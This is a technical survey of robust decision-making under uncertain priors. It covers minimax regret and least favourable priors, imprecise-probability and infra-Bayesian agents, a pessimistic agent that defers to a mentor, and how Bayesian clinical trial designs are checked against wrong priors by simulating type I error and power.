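Kleine Buening and colleagues searched among beta priors for the worst one. With two arms that succeed or fail and a discount factor of 0.9, it was about Beta(0.8, 0.8) for both arms. This is close to the uniform Beta(1, 1), with slightly more weight on very good and very bad arms. With more arms or a higher discount factor, the worst prior is more concentrated around middling success rates. In all cases, it makes the arms look the same at the start.

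A simpler decision shows what makes a prior least favourable. In *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (2026), a planner has one noisy estimate of a policy's effect in each of several groups and must decide where to adopt it. Suppose the true effect in a group has size $t$ and the estimate has a standard error of 1. A planner who adopts the policy wherever the estimate is positive is wrong with probability $\Phi(-t)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, and so loses $t\,\Phi(-t)$ on average. This average loss is small when the effect is tiny, because a mistake loses little, and when the effect is large, because mistakes are rare. It peaks at $t \approx 0.75$, where the planner is wrong 23% of the time and loses 0.17. The least favourable prior therefore makes every group's effect either 0.75 or −0.75 with equal probability. Going by the sign of the estimate is the minimax rule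 here, and it needs no elaborate calculation.

### Comparisons with uniform priors

On five sets of 16 random MDPs, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that minimax policies had significantly lower worst-case regret than policies that were Bayes-optimal for a uniform prior. An exact minimax policy minimizes worst-case regret by definition, so the result mainly confirms that the method for computing it works.

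Their harder test used MDPs with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, and Dirichlet priors. They trained a minimax policy by gradient descent-ascent, a second policy for the uniform prior, and a third for the worst prior they had found. They then evaluated all three on six distributions, including one that always produced the five-state chain from earlier experiments. The minimax policy was the most robust overall. However, all three policies are approximations, and testing on six distributions cannot establish the worst case over infinitely many.

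*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applies the idea to an agent that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Each group of partners is a different environment. The first test is three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earns 4 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player 0. The table shows total rewards with the partners used in training.

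| Training aim | Average reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average under a uniform prior | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Highest worst-case reward | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

Each policy does best on the objective it was trained for. Training for worst-case reward produces an agent that nearly always defects, because training keeps pairing it with a partner who always defects. Two copies of this agent earn 3 each when they could have earned 12. Compared with the uniform prior, training for low regret reduces the largest regret by about a quarter and lowers average reward by only 0.31.

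The second test is a cooking game with neural networks. Both minimax methods beat uniform training even on average reward over the training partners. The average was 267 with the worst-case reward method, 232 with the regret method and 210 with uniform training. A fully optimised uniform policy would have scored at least as high as the other two, so uniform training must not have found the best policy for its own objective. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mix of partners in minimax training acted as a curriculum and sped up learning. These scores are therefore weak evidence about the minimax solution. The regret method may have done worse than the reward method because it requires the best achievable score with every group of partners, which Villin and colleagues had to estimate by training a separate agent for each group for ten million steps.

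### Environments that the worst case ignores

Approximate training gives another reason to avoid a fixed prior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99.9% of training mazes, a mouse that always goes there loses at most 0.001 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore produce such a mouse. If training instead brings worst-case regret to within 0.01 of its minimum, the mouse is within 0.01 of the optimum for any distribution over the same mazes. In the paper's experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on a fixed distribution but did not always find a minimax policy.

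This guarantee is so strong because the mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can be perfect in every maze. An agent that has to discover its environment cannot avoid some regret, and the minimax criterion then has a weakness. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) calls it regret stagnation. In the paper's example, two T-shaped mazes look identical, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent gets 1 for the correct side and −1 for the wrong one. It can only guess, so its regret is 1. Other, ordinary mazes have a reward of 0.9, so regret there can never exceed 0.9. Nature therefore puts half its weight on each T-maze and none on the ordinary mazes, and an agent that never learns to solve an ordinary maze still counts as minimax optimal.

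The least favourable prior has thus excluded environments that the agent might well face. Beukman and colleagues propose solving the game in stages. The agent keeps its minimax behaviour in every situation that can arise in the T-mazes, then plays a new game over the remaining mazes, and repeats the process. The original bound still holds, and regret in the remaining mazes cannot rise. Their algorithm did significantly better than standard minimax training where much of the regret was unavoidable.

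### The price of favouring an arm

A designer may have good reason to favour one arm, such as a company's existing strategy, and accept somewhat higher regret if another turns out to be best. Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, shows how expensive this is. Let $B_i$ be the worst-case regret measured against arm $i$, over $n$ rounds with $K$ arms. For any algorithm, Bayesian or not, these numbers must satisfy

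$$B_i \ge \min\Big\{n,\ \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{n}{B_j}\Big\} \quad \text{for every } i,$$

up to constant factors, and some algorithm achieves every combination that does. The boundary of this set is the Pareto regret frontier, where lowering regret for one arm means raising it for another.

The reason is that the agent loses reward by checking the other arms. If it may lose at most $B_k$ when arm $k$ is best, it must detect when arm $k$ is better than the favoured arm by about $B_k/n$, since missing a gap a few times that size would lose more than $B_k$. Detecting a gap of $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls. If the favoured arm is in fact better by $\Delta$, those pulls lose about $1/\Delta$, which is $n/B_k$ when $\Delta = B_k/n$. Adding this loss over all the other arms gives the sum.

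With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants, an algorithm that treats the arms equally can have a worst-case regret of 300 for each. Reducing one arm's regret to 100 raises that of the other nine to 900. Reducing it to 10 raises theirs to 9,000, which is nearly all the available reward. The increase would be far smaller if the agent saw every arm's reward in each round. Regret for an arm with prior weight $\rho$ is then of order $\sqrt{n\ln(1/\rho)}$, so raising one arm's weight from 0.1 to 0.99 reduces its regret from about 152 to 10 and raises that of the others only to about 261.

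Lattimore also simulated an algorithm that favours some arms, with ten arms and 5,000 rounds. It did better than a version that treats all arms equally when one of the two most favoured arms was best, and worse in the other eight cases. *Causal Bandits* (2024) finds a similar trade-off for agents designed to exploit a helpful causal structure. The product of their regret when that structure is present and their worst-case regret when it is absent must be at least of the order of the number of actions times $T$.

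### Choosing the set of environments

A minimax policy depends heavily on which environments are in the set, but not on how likely the designer thinks each one is. Suppose we add to the one-step example an environment where the first arm gives a reward of 0 and the second gives 10. If the agent takes the first arm with probability $x$, its regret there is $10x$. The minimax policy now equalises $1-x$ and $10x$, so it takes the first arm only 9% of the time instead of 67%, even if the designer considers the new environment extremely unlikely.

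If the true environment is outside the set, the guarantee holds only to the extent that the set contains a similar one. Villin and colleagues prove that if each true group of partners is within $\varepsilon$ of one in training, worst-case reward falls by less than $\varepsilon T^2 r/2$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $r$ the largest reward per round. In their Prisoner's Dilemma test, $\varepsilon$ was 0.5, so the bound allows a fall of 11.25 from a guaranteed reward of only 3. The measured worst case with 512 new partner policies was still 3.00.

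A compromise is to restrict the priors nature can choose. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis suggest fixing the expected value of some statistic, and Villin and colleagues mention allowing only priors close to a subjective one. In the example with the added environment, if nature may give that environment a probability of at most 1%, the agent's best choice is again to take the first arm two thirds of the time, with a worst-case average regret of about 0.40. The designer no longer has to name a single prior, but still has to decide which ones to allow. The agent could also keep several of those priors and update each as it learns.

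## Can an agent learn well with a set of priors instead of one?

A designer who cannot settle on one prior can give the agent several at once. The usual argument for using a set of priors comes from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes it with two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People are asked to price bets that pay $100 if a ball drawn from one of the urns is a certain colour. They usually value red and black equally within each urn, but value both less in the second urn. No single prior explains this, because the probabilities of red and black sum to one, so the two bets on either urn should be worth $100 together. Economists call the extra uncertainty about the second urn ambiguity.

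Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that fits this behaviour, known as maxmin expected utility. The agent has a set $C$ of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst case:

$$\max_a\ \min_{p \in C}\ \mathbb{E}_p[r(a)].$$

Suppose the agent thinks that the probability of red in the second urn could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. A bet on red is then worth $40, because the worst case is a probability of 0.4. A bet on black is also worth $40, because its worst case is a probability of red of 0.6. Either bet on the first urn is worth $50. The rule is a game against nature, like the search for a least favourable prior, but here nature minimises reward instead of maximising regret. Randomising can help here too. If the agent tosses a coin to choose its colour, it expects $50 from the second urn whatever the proportion of red.

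### Updating a set

The simplest way to learn with a set is to apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately. Peter Walley's imprecise beta model does this with every beta prior whose imaginary successes and failures add up to a fixed number $s$, often 2. After $k$ successes in $n$ trials, the posterior means range from

$$\frac{k}{n+s} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{k+s}{n+s}.$$

With $s = 2$, the range is 0 to 1 before any data, 0.50 to 0.67 after 6 successes in 10 trials, and 0.599 to 0.601 after 600 in 1,000. The range narrows quickly because each prior has only as much weight as two observations.

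With some sets of priors, data may never narrow the range of estimated success rates. Suppose that for every possible success rate, the set contains a prior that is certain of it. Bayes' rule cannot change a certain belief, so the range stays at 0 to 1. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, solve this by keeping a prior only if the probability it assigned to the data is at least a fixed fraction of the highest probability that any prior assigned. With a threshold of one tenth, the range is 0.28 to 0.87 after 6 successes in 10 trials and 0.57 to 0.63 after 600 in 1,000. They designed the model for complicated environments, where they consider ordinary Bayesian agents "implausibly ambitious" about what they can learn.

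However, discarding priors can have an odd effect. Heyen (2014) shows that it often makes the agent prefer a bet on an ambiguous urn to the same bet on an urn with known odds. Suppose two urns each contain either 90% or 50% red balls. A fair coin flip determined the first urn's version. For the second, the agent knows only that the 90% version had a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent values a bet on red at 0.70 of the prize for the first urn and 0.54 for the second. Someone then draws a red ball from each urn and puts it back. With a strict threshold of 0.9, the agent discards every prior that gave the 90% version of the second urn a probability below about 0.685. It now values the bets at 0.76 and 0.82, so it prefers the ambiguous urn. If it had kept and updated every prior, it would value the second bet at only 0.57. Heyen offers two changes to the model, either of which avoids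 the problem.

In simple problems with one urn, the ambiguity in Epstein and Schneider's model disappears with enough data, and the agent learns the truth. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* uses a different plausibility test, under which some ambiguity may remain forever.

### Why an agent may abandon its own plan

Updating each prior separately can also make an agent act against its earlier plans. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $100. Otherwise the agent learns that it isn't yellow and bets on red or black, winning $100 if it is right.

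Before the draw, the agent plans to bet on black, because it would then win with a black or yellow ball, which has a probability of 2/3 under every prior. If it planned to bet on red, it would win with a red or yellow ball, which may have a probability as low as 1/3. But once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, black might have a probability of 0, since there may be no black balls, while red has a probability of at least 1/3. The agent then switches to red, so it follows the plan with the lower guaranteed chance of winning.

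In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) require that an agent stick to its plans, and from this they derive prior-by-prior updating and a condition on the set of priors called rectangularity. If the set contains two priors, it must also contain the prior that takes its probabilities for the first observation from one and for everything afterwards from the other. In the urn, one prior says that no balls are yellow, and another says that no balls are black. Combining the first prior's probability of yellow with the second's beliefs about the remaining colours makes red certain. Once the set includes this combination, a plan to bet on black guarantees nothing, so the agent plans to bet on red from the start. It is now consistent, but only because its set includes a prior that it knows to be false, since just 30 of the 90 balls are red.

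Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, propose a general version of this repair, which adds only the priors needed to make the set rectangular. For an agent using the maxmin rule, no condition weaker than rectangularity ensures consistency.

Infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, changes the updating rule instead. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how it works. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent still counts the reward it would have expected from them. In the urn, let $b$ be the probability of black under some prior, so that yellow has probability $2/3 - b$. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, the agent scores its options under this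 prior as

$$\text{black: } b + \big(\tfrac23 - b\big) = \tfrac23, \qquad \text{red: } \tfrac13 + \big(\tfrac23 - b\big) = 1 - b.$$

The worst case is 2/3 for black and 1/3 for red, so the agent sticks to its plan. A final rescaling does not change this ranking. The set needs no extra priors, but the agent's choice now depends on what it would have won with a yellow ball, even though it knows the ball isn't yellow.

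### Pessimism and exploration

Suppose an agent with Walley's set of priors can choose between a safe arm that always gives 0.5 and an arm it has never tried. The worst-case mean of the unknown arm is 0, so the agent always plays safe and never gets data on the other arm. Planning ahead doesn't help. A sufficiently patient agent with the single sceptical prior Beta(1,20) would test the arm, but Walley's set contains priors that put almost all their weight on success rates near zero. However patient the agent is, testing the arm lowers its expected reward under some of these priors, while playing safe guarantees 0.5 per round under all of them. Discarding implausible priors doesn't help either, because without data every prior fits equally well.

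An optimistic agent, which acts on the upper end of the range, starts with the unknown arm and abandons it once failures outnumber successes by three. If the arm succeeds 30% of the time, the agent abandons it after 7.5 pulls on average, with an average total loss of 1.5 units of reward. If the arm succeeds 70% of the time, the pessimistic agent loses 0.2 in every round, while the optimistic one usually stays with the better arm but has a 7.9% chance of abandoning it forever. The range narrows as $1/n$, which is too fast to guarantee that the agent learns well in every environment, as Kolter and Ng showed for exploration bonuses.

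Optimism is dangerous when a failure does serious harm. Aryal and colleagues tested this with two arms that succeed 30% and 70% of the time. Worlds are either safe or risky, and in risky worlds the arm that succeeds more often occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. Their infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm succeeds more often, but it doesn't assign a probability to whether the world is risky. Instead, it plans for the worse of the two cases. They compared it with Bayesian agents that choose the action with the highest expected reward.

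| Worlds in the test | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 |

Pessimism prevented a large loss in risky worlds. In safe worlds, the arms differ by 0.4 per round, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled the worse arm 99 times. Thompson sampling with the wrong prior had a median regret of 595.2, little better than the greedy Bayesian agent's.

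The experiment does not show that the agent needed a set of priors, because a single, moderately cautious prior would have protected it about as well in this test and lost about as much reward in safe worlds. The reported regrets imply that the trapped arm gives −1,000 in about 1% of pulls, which lowers its average reward by 10. A Bayesian agent would therefore also avoid the better-looking arm if it gave risky worlds a probability above about 4%.

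### Leaving exploration to a mentor

A pessimistic agent can still learn about new actions if someone else tries them. With Walley's set, three successes in three trials by another person would raise the unknown arm's worst-case mean to 0.6, and the agent would start using that arm.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build an agent on this idea. It starts with one prior over a countable class of environments and forms a set from its posterior by adding the most probable environments until their combined weight exceeds a fixed level $\beta$, such as 0.95. It follows the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. To decide whether to let a mentor act instead, it samples one environment and one model of the mentor from its posteriors. It hands over control if the mentor's value in the sampled environment would exceed the agent's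 own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's actual policy both have positive prior probability, and that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing control to the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time. But as the agent's pessimism $\beta$ approaches 1, it becomes almost certain that the agent never does anything the mentor would never do, provided that a program can recognise such actions quickly enough. So if the mentor never tries an unknown arm,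 a very pessimistic agent probably won't either.

This caution is what makes the agent safe. Take any event that has never happened and that a program can recognise with limited time and memory. The agent's class then contains a copy of the true environment that differs in only one respect, which is that all rewards are zero once the event occurs. Until then, the copy and the true environment make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights, $c$, never changes. As long as the copy is in the agent's set, any policy that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses something else or hands over control. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes the event for the first time with a probability of at least

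$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true environment.

The required pessimism can be extreme. With $w = 0.01$ and $c = 0.001$, a 99% guarantee needs $\beta$ to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent can first watch the mentor, which can make $w$ large. But even at $w = 0.9$, the required $\beta$ is 0.999991, because watching does not change $c$. The copies resemble the punishing environment in a dogmatic prior, but here the designer wants their effect. The agent does not need to know which events are bad, so it also avoids harmless and useful new ones. The results do not show how quickly the agent catches up with the mentor, and exact computation is feasible only for very simple classes of environments.

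### Separating what the agent can learn from what it cannot

Kosoy's approach lets an agent explore while planning for the worst. In her bandit problems, each hypothesis assigns every arm a set of possible distributions over outcomes. Each time the agent pulls an arm, nature may pick any distribution from that arm's set, and its choice may depend on what has happened before. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true but can learn this from experience. It plans for the worst only about which distributions nature will pick from the true hypothesis's sets.

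In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but they divide these unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. The division may depend on the weather, the films and even the traffic lights. The city can learn the average number of trips and choose the light settings that work best under the worst possible division.

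Let $v_H(a)$ be the expected reward of arm $a$ when nature makes the worst choice that hypothesis $H$ allows. If $H$ is true, regret over $N$ rounds is

$$N \max_a v_H(a) \;-\; \min_{\text{nature}}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t.$$

This compares the agent with the best guarantee available to someone who knows $H$. That standard is weaker than the reward of the best arm, because the actual environment may be more favorable than the worst case.

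Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, is optimistic about hypotheses and pessimistic within each one. It keeps a collection of hypotheses that are consistent with the data and picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It pulls that hypothesis's best arm until the results are informative enough to shrink the collection, and then picks again. If the optimistic hypothesis is right, the agent gets the reward it was promised. If the rewards fall short, the data provide evidence against the hypothesis. Kosoy proves that regret is at most of order

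$$\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\,\sqrt{N},$$

apart from logarithms and a term that hardly grows with $N$. Here $D_Z$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, $D_W$ is the number of equations that define each set, and $R$ and $S$ describe the geometry of the problem. If there is a clear gap between hypotheses that recommend different arms, regret grows only with $\log N$.

The proof assumes that the hypotheses fit into a finite-dimensional space and that reward depends on outcomes in a regular way. It also assumes that each set consists of all distributions whose average outcome satisfies certain linear equations, such as a fixed total number of trips. Inequalities, such as a minimum number of trips, can be much harder to learn from. Kosoy constructs a family of problems that approaches this case. For outcomes with $D$ dimensions, regret in these problems grows at least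 as fast as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. At $D = 21$ the exponent is 0.9, so average regret per round falls very slowly.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extend the theory to more general problems and reduce the factor $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$. They also point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that an agent with low regret against all the true ones must do about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. This changes the outcome for the untried arm. Suppose the hypotheses are that the arm's average reward is always at least 0.1, always at least 0.2, and so on. If the average is 0.7 in every round, the hypothesis "at least 0.7" is true. An agent with low regret against it must earn nearly 0.7 per round in the long run, so it cannot stay with the safe arm.

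Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to MDPs in which nature chooses each transition from a set. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and a suitable limit on total reward, regret is at most of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with rewards on the same scale, the new bound is smaller after about 156,000 episodes when there are five states and two actions. Regret here is measured against guaranteed reward, which matters because regret against the best policy in hindsight could grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for these MDPs is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match the $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

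### Ignorance in a universal prior

One can interpret AIXI's prior as a set of beliefs because it leaves some probability unassigned. Some programs in the universal mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of all possible continuations may sum to less than one. Researchers usually treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and gets no further reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) treat it as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then has one belief for every way of assigning the missing probability to continuations, and it judges each policy by its lowest expected value under any of these beliefs.

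Wyeth and Hutter prove that this worst-case value equals AIXI's usual one if rewards are never negative and can be zero, because the worst continuation is then one without any reward. They also extend AIXI to goals other than reward. An optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that events matter less and less the further in the future they are. If a program can approximate the utility function and the agent's beliefs from below, it can also approximate the best worst-case value from below. Under the death interpretation, this approximation of the value can fail when negative rewards are possible.

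The two interpretations can lead to different actions if the lowest possible reward is above zero. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the agent receives it. Rewards in successive rounds have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if an ending means death. If an ending means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 in every round, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3. An agent that assumes the worst about its ignorance therefore prefers action 2, while an agent that expects death prefers action 1.

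Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, but they don't think ignorance by itself justifies pessimism. One could instead rescale the probabilities to sum to one, as Solomonoff did. Their set of priors also covers only the missing probability and keeps the weights of the environments fixed. When rewards can be zero, the agent values every policy just as AIXI does, so a dogmatic prior would trap it too.

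### Is the set as arbitrary as the prior?

Aryal and colleagues argue that a designer who cannot justify a single prior can still justify a set, because a set can express exactly what the designer knows. In one of their examples, the first arm succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities may change every round. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over these ranges, and its choice of arm can depend on that prior. The infra-Bayesian agent needs only the ranges and always pulls the second arm, which guarantees a success probability of at least 0.4. It would not switch even if the first arm kept succeeding more often, because an adversary could be trying to lure it there.

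This answer works if the designer knows the limits. If the second arm's lower limit were 0.25 instead of 0.4, the agent would always pull the first arm, so a guess about the limits matters as much as a guess about a prior. The choice of $s$ in Walley's model matters in the same way. After 6 successes in 10 trials, the range is 0.50 to 0.67 for $s = 2$ but 0.20 to 0.87 for $s = 20$. One argument for the usual choice of $s = 2$ is that its range includes the estimates from both the uniform prior (0.58) and the Jeffreys prior (0.59). But it excludes the estimate of 0.23 from the sceptical Beta(1,20) prior.

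Cohen and Hutter's set depends directly on a prior. If a dogmatic prior kept about 99% of the weight on the punishing environment, the set at $\beta = 0.95$ would contain only that environment, and the agent's own policy would be as submissive as AIXI's. The agent could still escape through the mentor, because the guarantee that it eventually matches the mentor requires only that the true environment has positive weight.

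Appel and Kosoy have a better answer, because their bounds hold for every hypothesis in the class and do not depend on how plausible the designer finds each one. They argue that a set of possible behaviours may be much easier to specify than a full model, for example when a robot works around people. Adding hypotheses to a finite class also raises the bound on the agent's estimation error only slightly, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Doubling that number adds about 0.7. The class must still contain a true hypothesis, and making hypotheses vaguer to ensure this weakens the guarantee. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward.

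## How do clinical trials test a Bayesian design against a wrong prior?

A set of priors protects an agent only if the designer has made the set wide enough. Designers of clinical trials use another safeguard. Before they enrol patients, they test the design against truths that contradict its prior. They assume a true effect for the treatment, simulate the trial thousands of times, and count how often it leads to the wrong conclusion. Then they repeat the test for other effects. Each test holds the truth fixed, as frequentist regret does, but the loss is a wrong conclusion instead of missed reward.

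### Error rates under a fixed truth

A trial's type I error rate is the probability of concluding that the treatment works if its true effect is zero. Power is the probability of that conclusion if the true effect has some stated size. Statisticians call such figures a design's operating characteristics. In conventional drug trials, sponsors (usually the drugs' developers) nearly always keep the type I error rate at or below 2.5%, counting only errors in the drug's favour. They then enrol enough patients for a power of 80% or 90%.

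Regulators have good reason to ask for these figures when a design is Bayesian, because the sponsor proposes the prior and profits if the drug is approved. A posterior probability of 98% that the drug works depends on that prior, so a reviewer who doubts the prior will doubt the 98% too. But both sides can agree on how often a worthless drug would pass the trial, because that calculation assumes the drug has no effect and treats the prior as part of the design.

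Some features of a trial, such as interim analyses and response-adaptive randomisation, make its error rates hard to calculate by hand. An interim analysis examines the data before the trial ends, usually to decide whether to stop early. Each one gives an ineffective drug another chance to appear effective by luck. If a sponsor uses a flat prior and declares success as soon as the posterior probability of benefit exceeds 0.975, the type I error rate is 2.5% with a single analysis at the end, 4.2% with two equally spaced analyses, and 7.1% with five. Response-adaptive randomisation gives new patients a higher chance of receiving whichever treatment has done better so far. Thompson sampling is the oldest example.

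### How the simulation works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its expectations in draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which covers trials where a Bayesian analysis provides the main evidence for a drug. FDA announced the draft on 12 January 2026 and took comments until 13 March. The guidance was still a draft in October, according to a webinar notice, CITI Program's *Navigating the FDA Bayesian Draft Guidance*, and its recommendations are not binding. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that in the draft FDA not only permits Bayesian methods but also expects sponsors to justify their priors and success criteria and to evaluate the design in advance.

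For a design that must control type I error, the evaluation usually works like this:

1. Write down the whole design, including the number of patients, the interim analyses, the prior and the rule for declaring success.
2. Choose a true effect, starting with zero, and true values for everything else that matters, such as how patients do without the drug.
3. Generate artificial patients from these values and run the trial on them, following its rules for stopping and allocation.
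4. Calculate the posterior from the design's own prior, and record whether the trial succeeds.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The share of successes estimates the type I error rate if the true effect is zero, and the power if it is positive.
6. Go back to step 2 with other true values, including ones that the prior considers unlikely.
7. If the results are unacceptable, change the prior, the threshold for success or the number of patients, and start again.

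With 10,000 simulated trials, an estimated error rate of 2.5% has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points. The FDA asks sponsors to submit the simulation code and compare complicated designs with simpler ones.

Small trials may not need simulation. Jacko prefers to calculate the operating characteristics exactly when a trial has two treatments and each patient's outcome is a success or a failure. The state of such a trial is the number of successes and failures on each treatment. A trial with 100 patients has about 4.6 million possible states, which a computer can work through one by one.

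### A prior worth 100 patients

Suppose a trial gives a drug to 100 patients whose improvements vary around an unknown mean $d$ with variance 1. Their average improvement, $\bar x$, then has a standard error of 0.1. An earlier trial with 100 patients found an average of 0.2, so the sponsor uses the prior $N(0.2,\,0.1^2)$. The sponsor will declare success if the posterior probability that $d > 0$ exceeds 0.975.

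The prior and the new data carry equal weight. The posterior therefore has mean $(0.2+\bar x)/2$ and standard deviation 0.0707, and the trial succeeds if

$$\frac{(0.2+\bar x)/2}{0.0707} > 1.96, \quad\text{which means}\quad \bar x > 0.077.$$

With a flat prior, $\bar x$ would have to exceed 0.196. The table compares these two designs with three others.

| Prior | Threshold for success | Average needed | Type I error rate | Power if $d = 0.2$ |
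|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.975 | 0.196 | 2.5% | 52% |
| $N(0.2,\,0.1^2)$ | 0.975 | 0.077 | 22% | 89% |
| $N(0.2,\,0.1^2)$ | 0.9974 | 0.196 | 2.5% | 52% |
| $N(0,\,0.1^2)$ | 0.975 | 0.277 | 0.3% | 22% |
| $N(-0.2,\,0.1^2)$ | 0.975 | 0.477 | Below 0.001% | 0.3% |

The favourable prior raises power from 52% to 89%, but it also gives a worthless drug a 22% chance of success. This prior puts the probability of benefit at 97.7% before the trial starts, so it meets the success criterion without any new patients. An early interim analysis would therefore be especially risky. After ten patients, a worthless drug would have a 43% chance of success. The FDA warns that designs are generally more sensitive to the prior when the sample is small or an interim analysis comes early.

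The last row shows why trial designers have to check power as well as type I error. Under the pessimistic prior, a worthless drug almost never passes the trial, but a useful one also fails 99.7% of the time.

A sceptical prior centred on zero can be useful in a trial with interim analyses, because stronger evidence is then needed early in the trial. With the prior $N(0,\,0.1^2)$, the average has to be at least 3.4 standard errors above zero after 50 patients and 2.8 after 100. The FDA accepts such priors as an alternative to changing the success rule at each interim analysis.

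### Why a stricter threshold removes the gain

The sponsor could bring the type I error rate back to 2.5% by raising the threshold to 0.9974. But the new average would then have to exceed 0.196, exactly as with a flat prior, and power would fall back to 52%. Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, prove that the same is true for many common types of trial.

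Their argument is that the historical data are already known when the new trial begins, so the conclusion of any analysis, however complicated, depends only on the new data. The analysis therefore amounts to a list of new results that count as success. In problems like this one, there is a uniformly most powerful test, which has the highest power against every positive effect among all tests with the same type I error rate. A Bayesian analysis that keeps to this rate is one of those tests, so it can't have more power than the uniformly most powerful one. The same reasoning covers methods that use less of the historical data when they disagree with the new data. In some other common problems, a similar result holds among tests that are at least as likely to succeed when the drug works as when it doesn't.

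A poorly designed method of borrowing outside data can even reduce a trial's power. Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues describe a trial in 40 children of a treatment that must beat a response rate of 20%. An artificial method borrows data from 100 adults, 30 of whom responded, only if exactly 30% of the children (12 of 40) also respond. When the threshold is raised to bring the type I error rate below 5%, the trial succeeds with 12 responders or with 16 or more, but not with 13, 14 or 15. If the true response rate is 30%, this design has a power of 25%, compared with 42% for the standard test, which requires at least 13 responders.

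### The Bayesian reply

Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to benefit from earlier trials must give up strict control of type I error, not that sponsors should ignore those trials. The Bayesian argument for giving it up is that the type I error rate is the chance of a positive result if the drug does nothing, while the earlier trial is evidence that it does something. Harrell, in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, contrasts the type I error rate with the chance that a positive result is wrong, which is what a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to prescribe an approved drug.

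If true effects in the worked example follow the sponsor's prior, about 81% of trials succeed, and only 0.4% of those successes involve a drug with no benefit. The 81% is the design's Bayesian power, or its power averaged over the prior. The FDA accepts such averages as a basis for judging some designs, but they are reassuring only to someone who accepts the prior.

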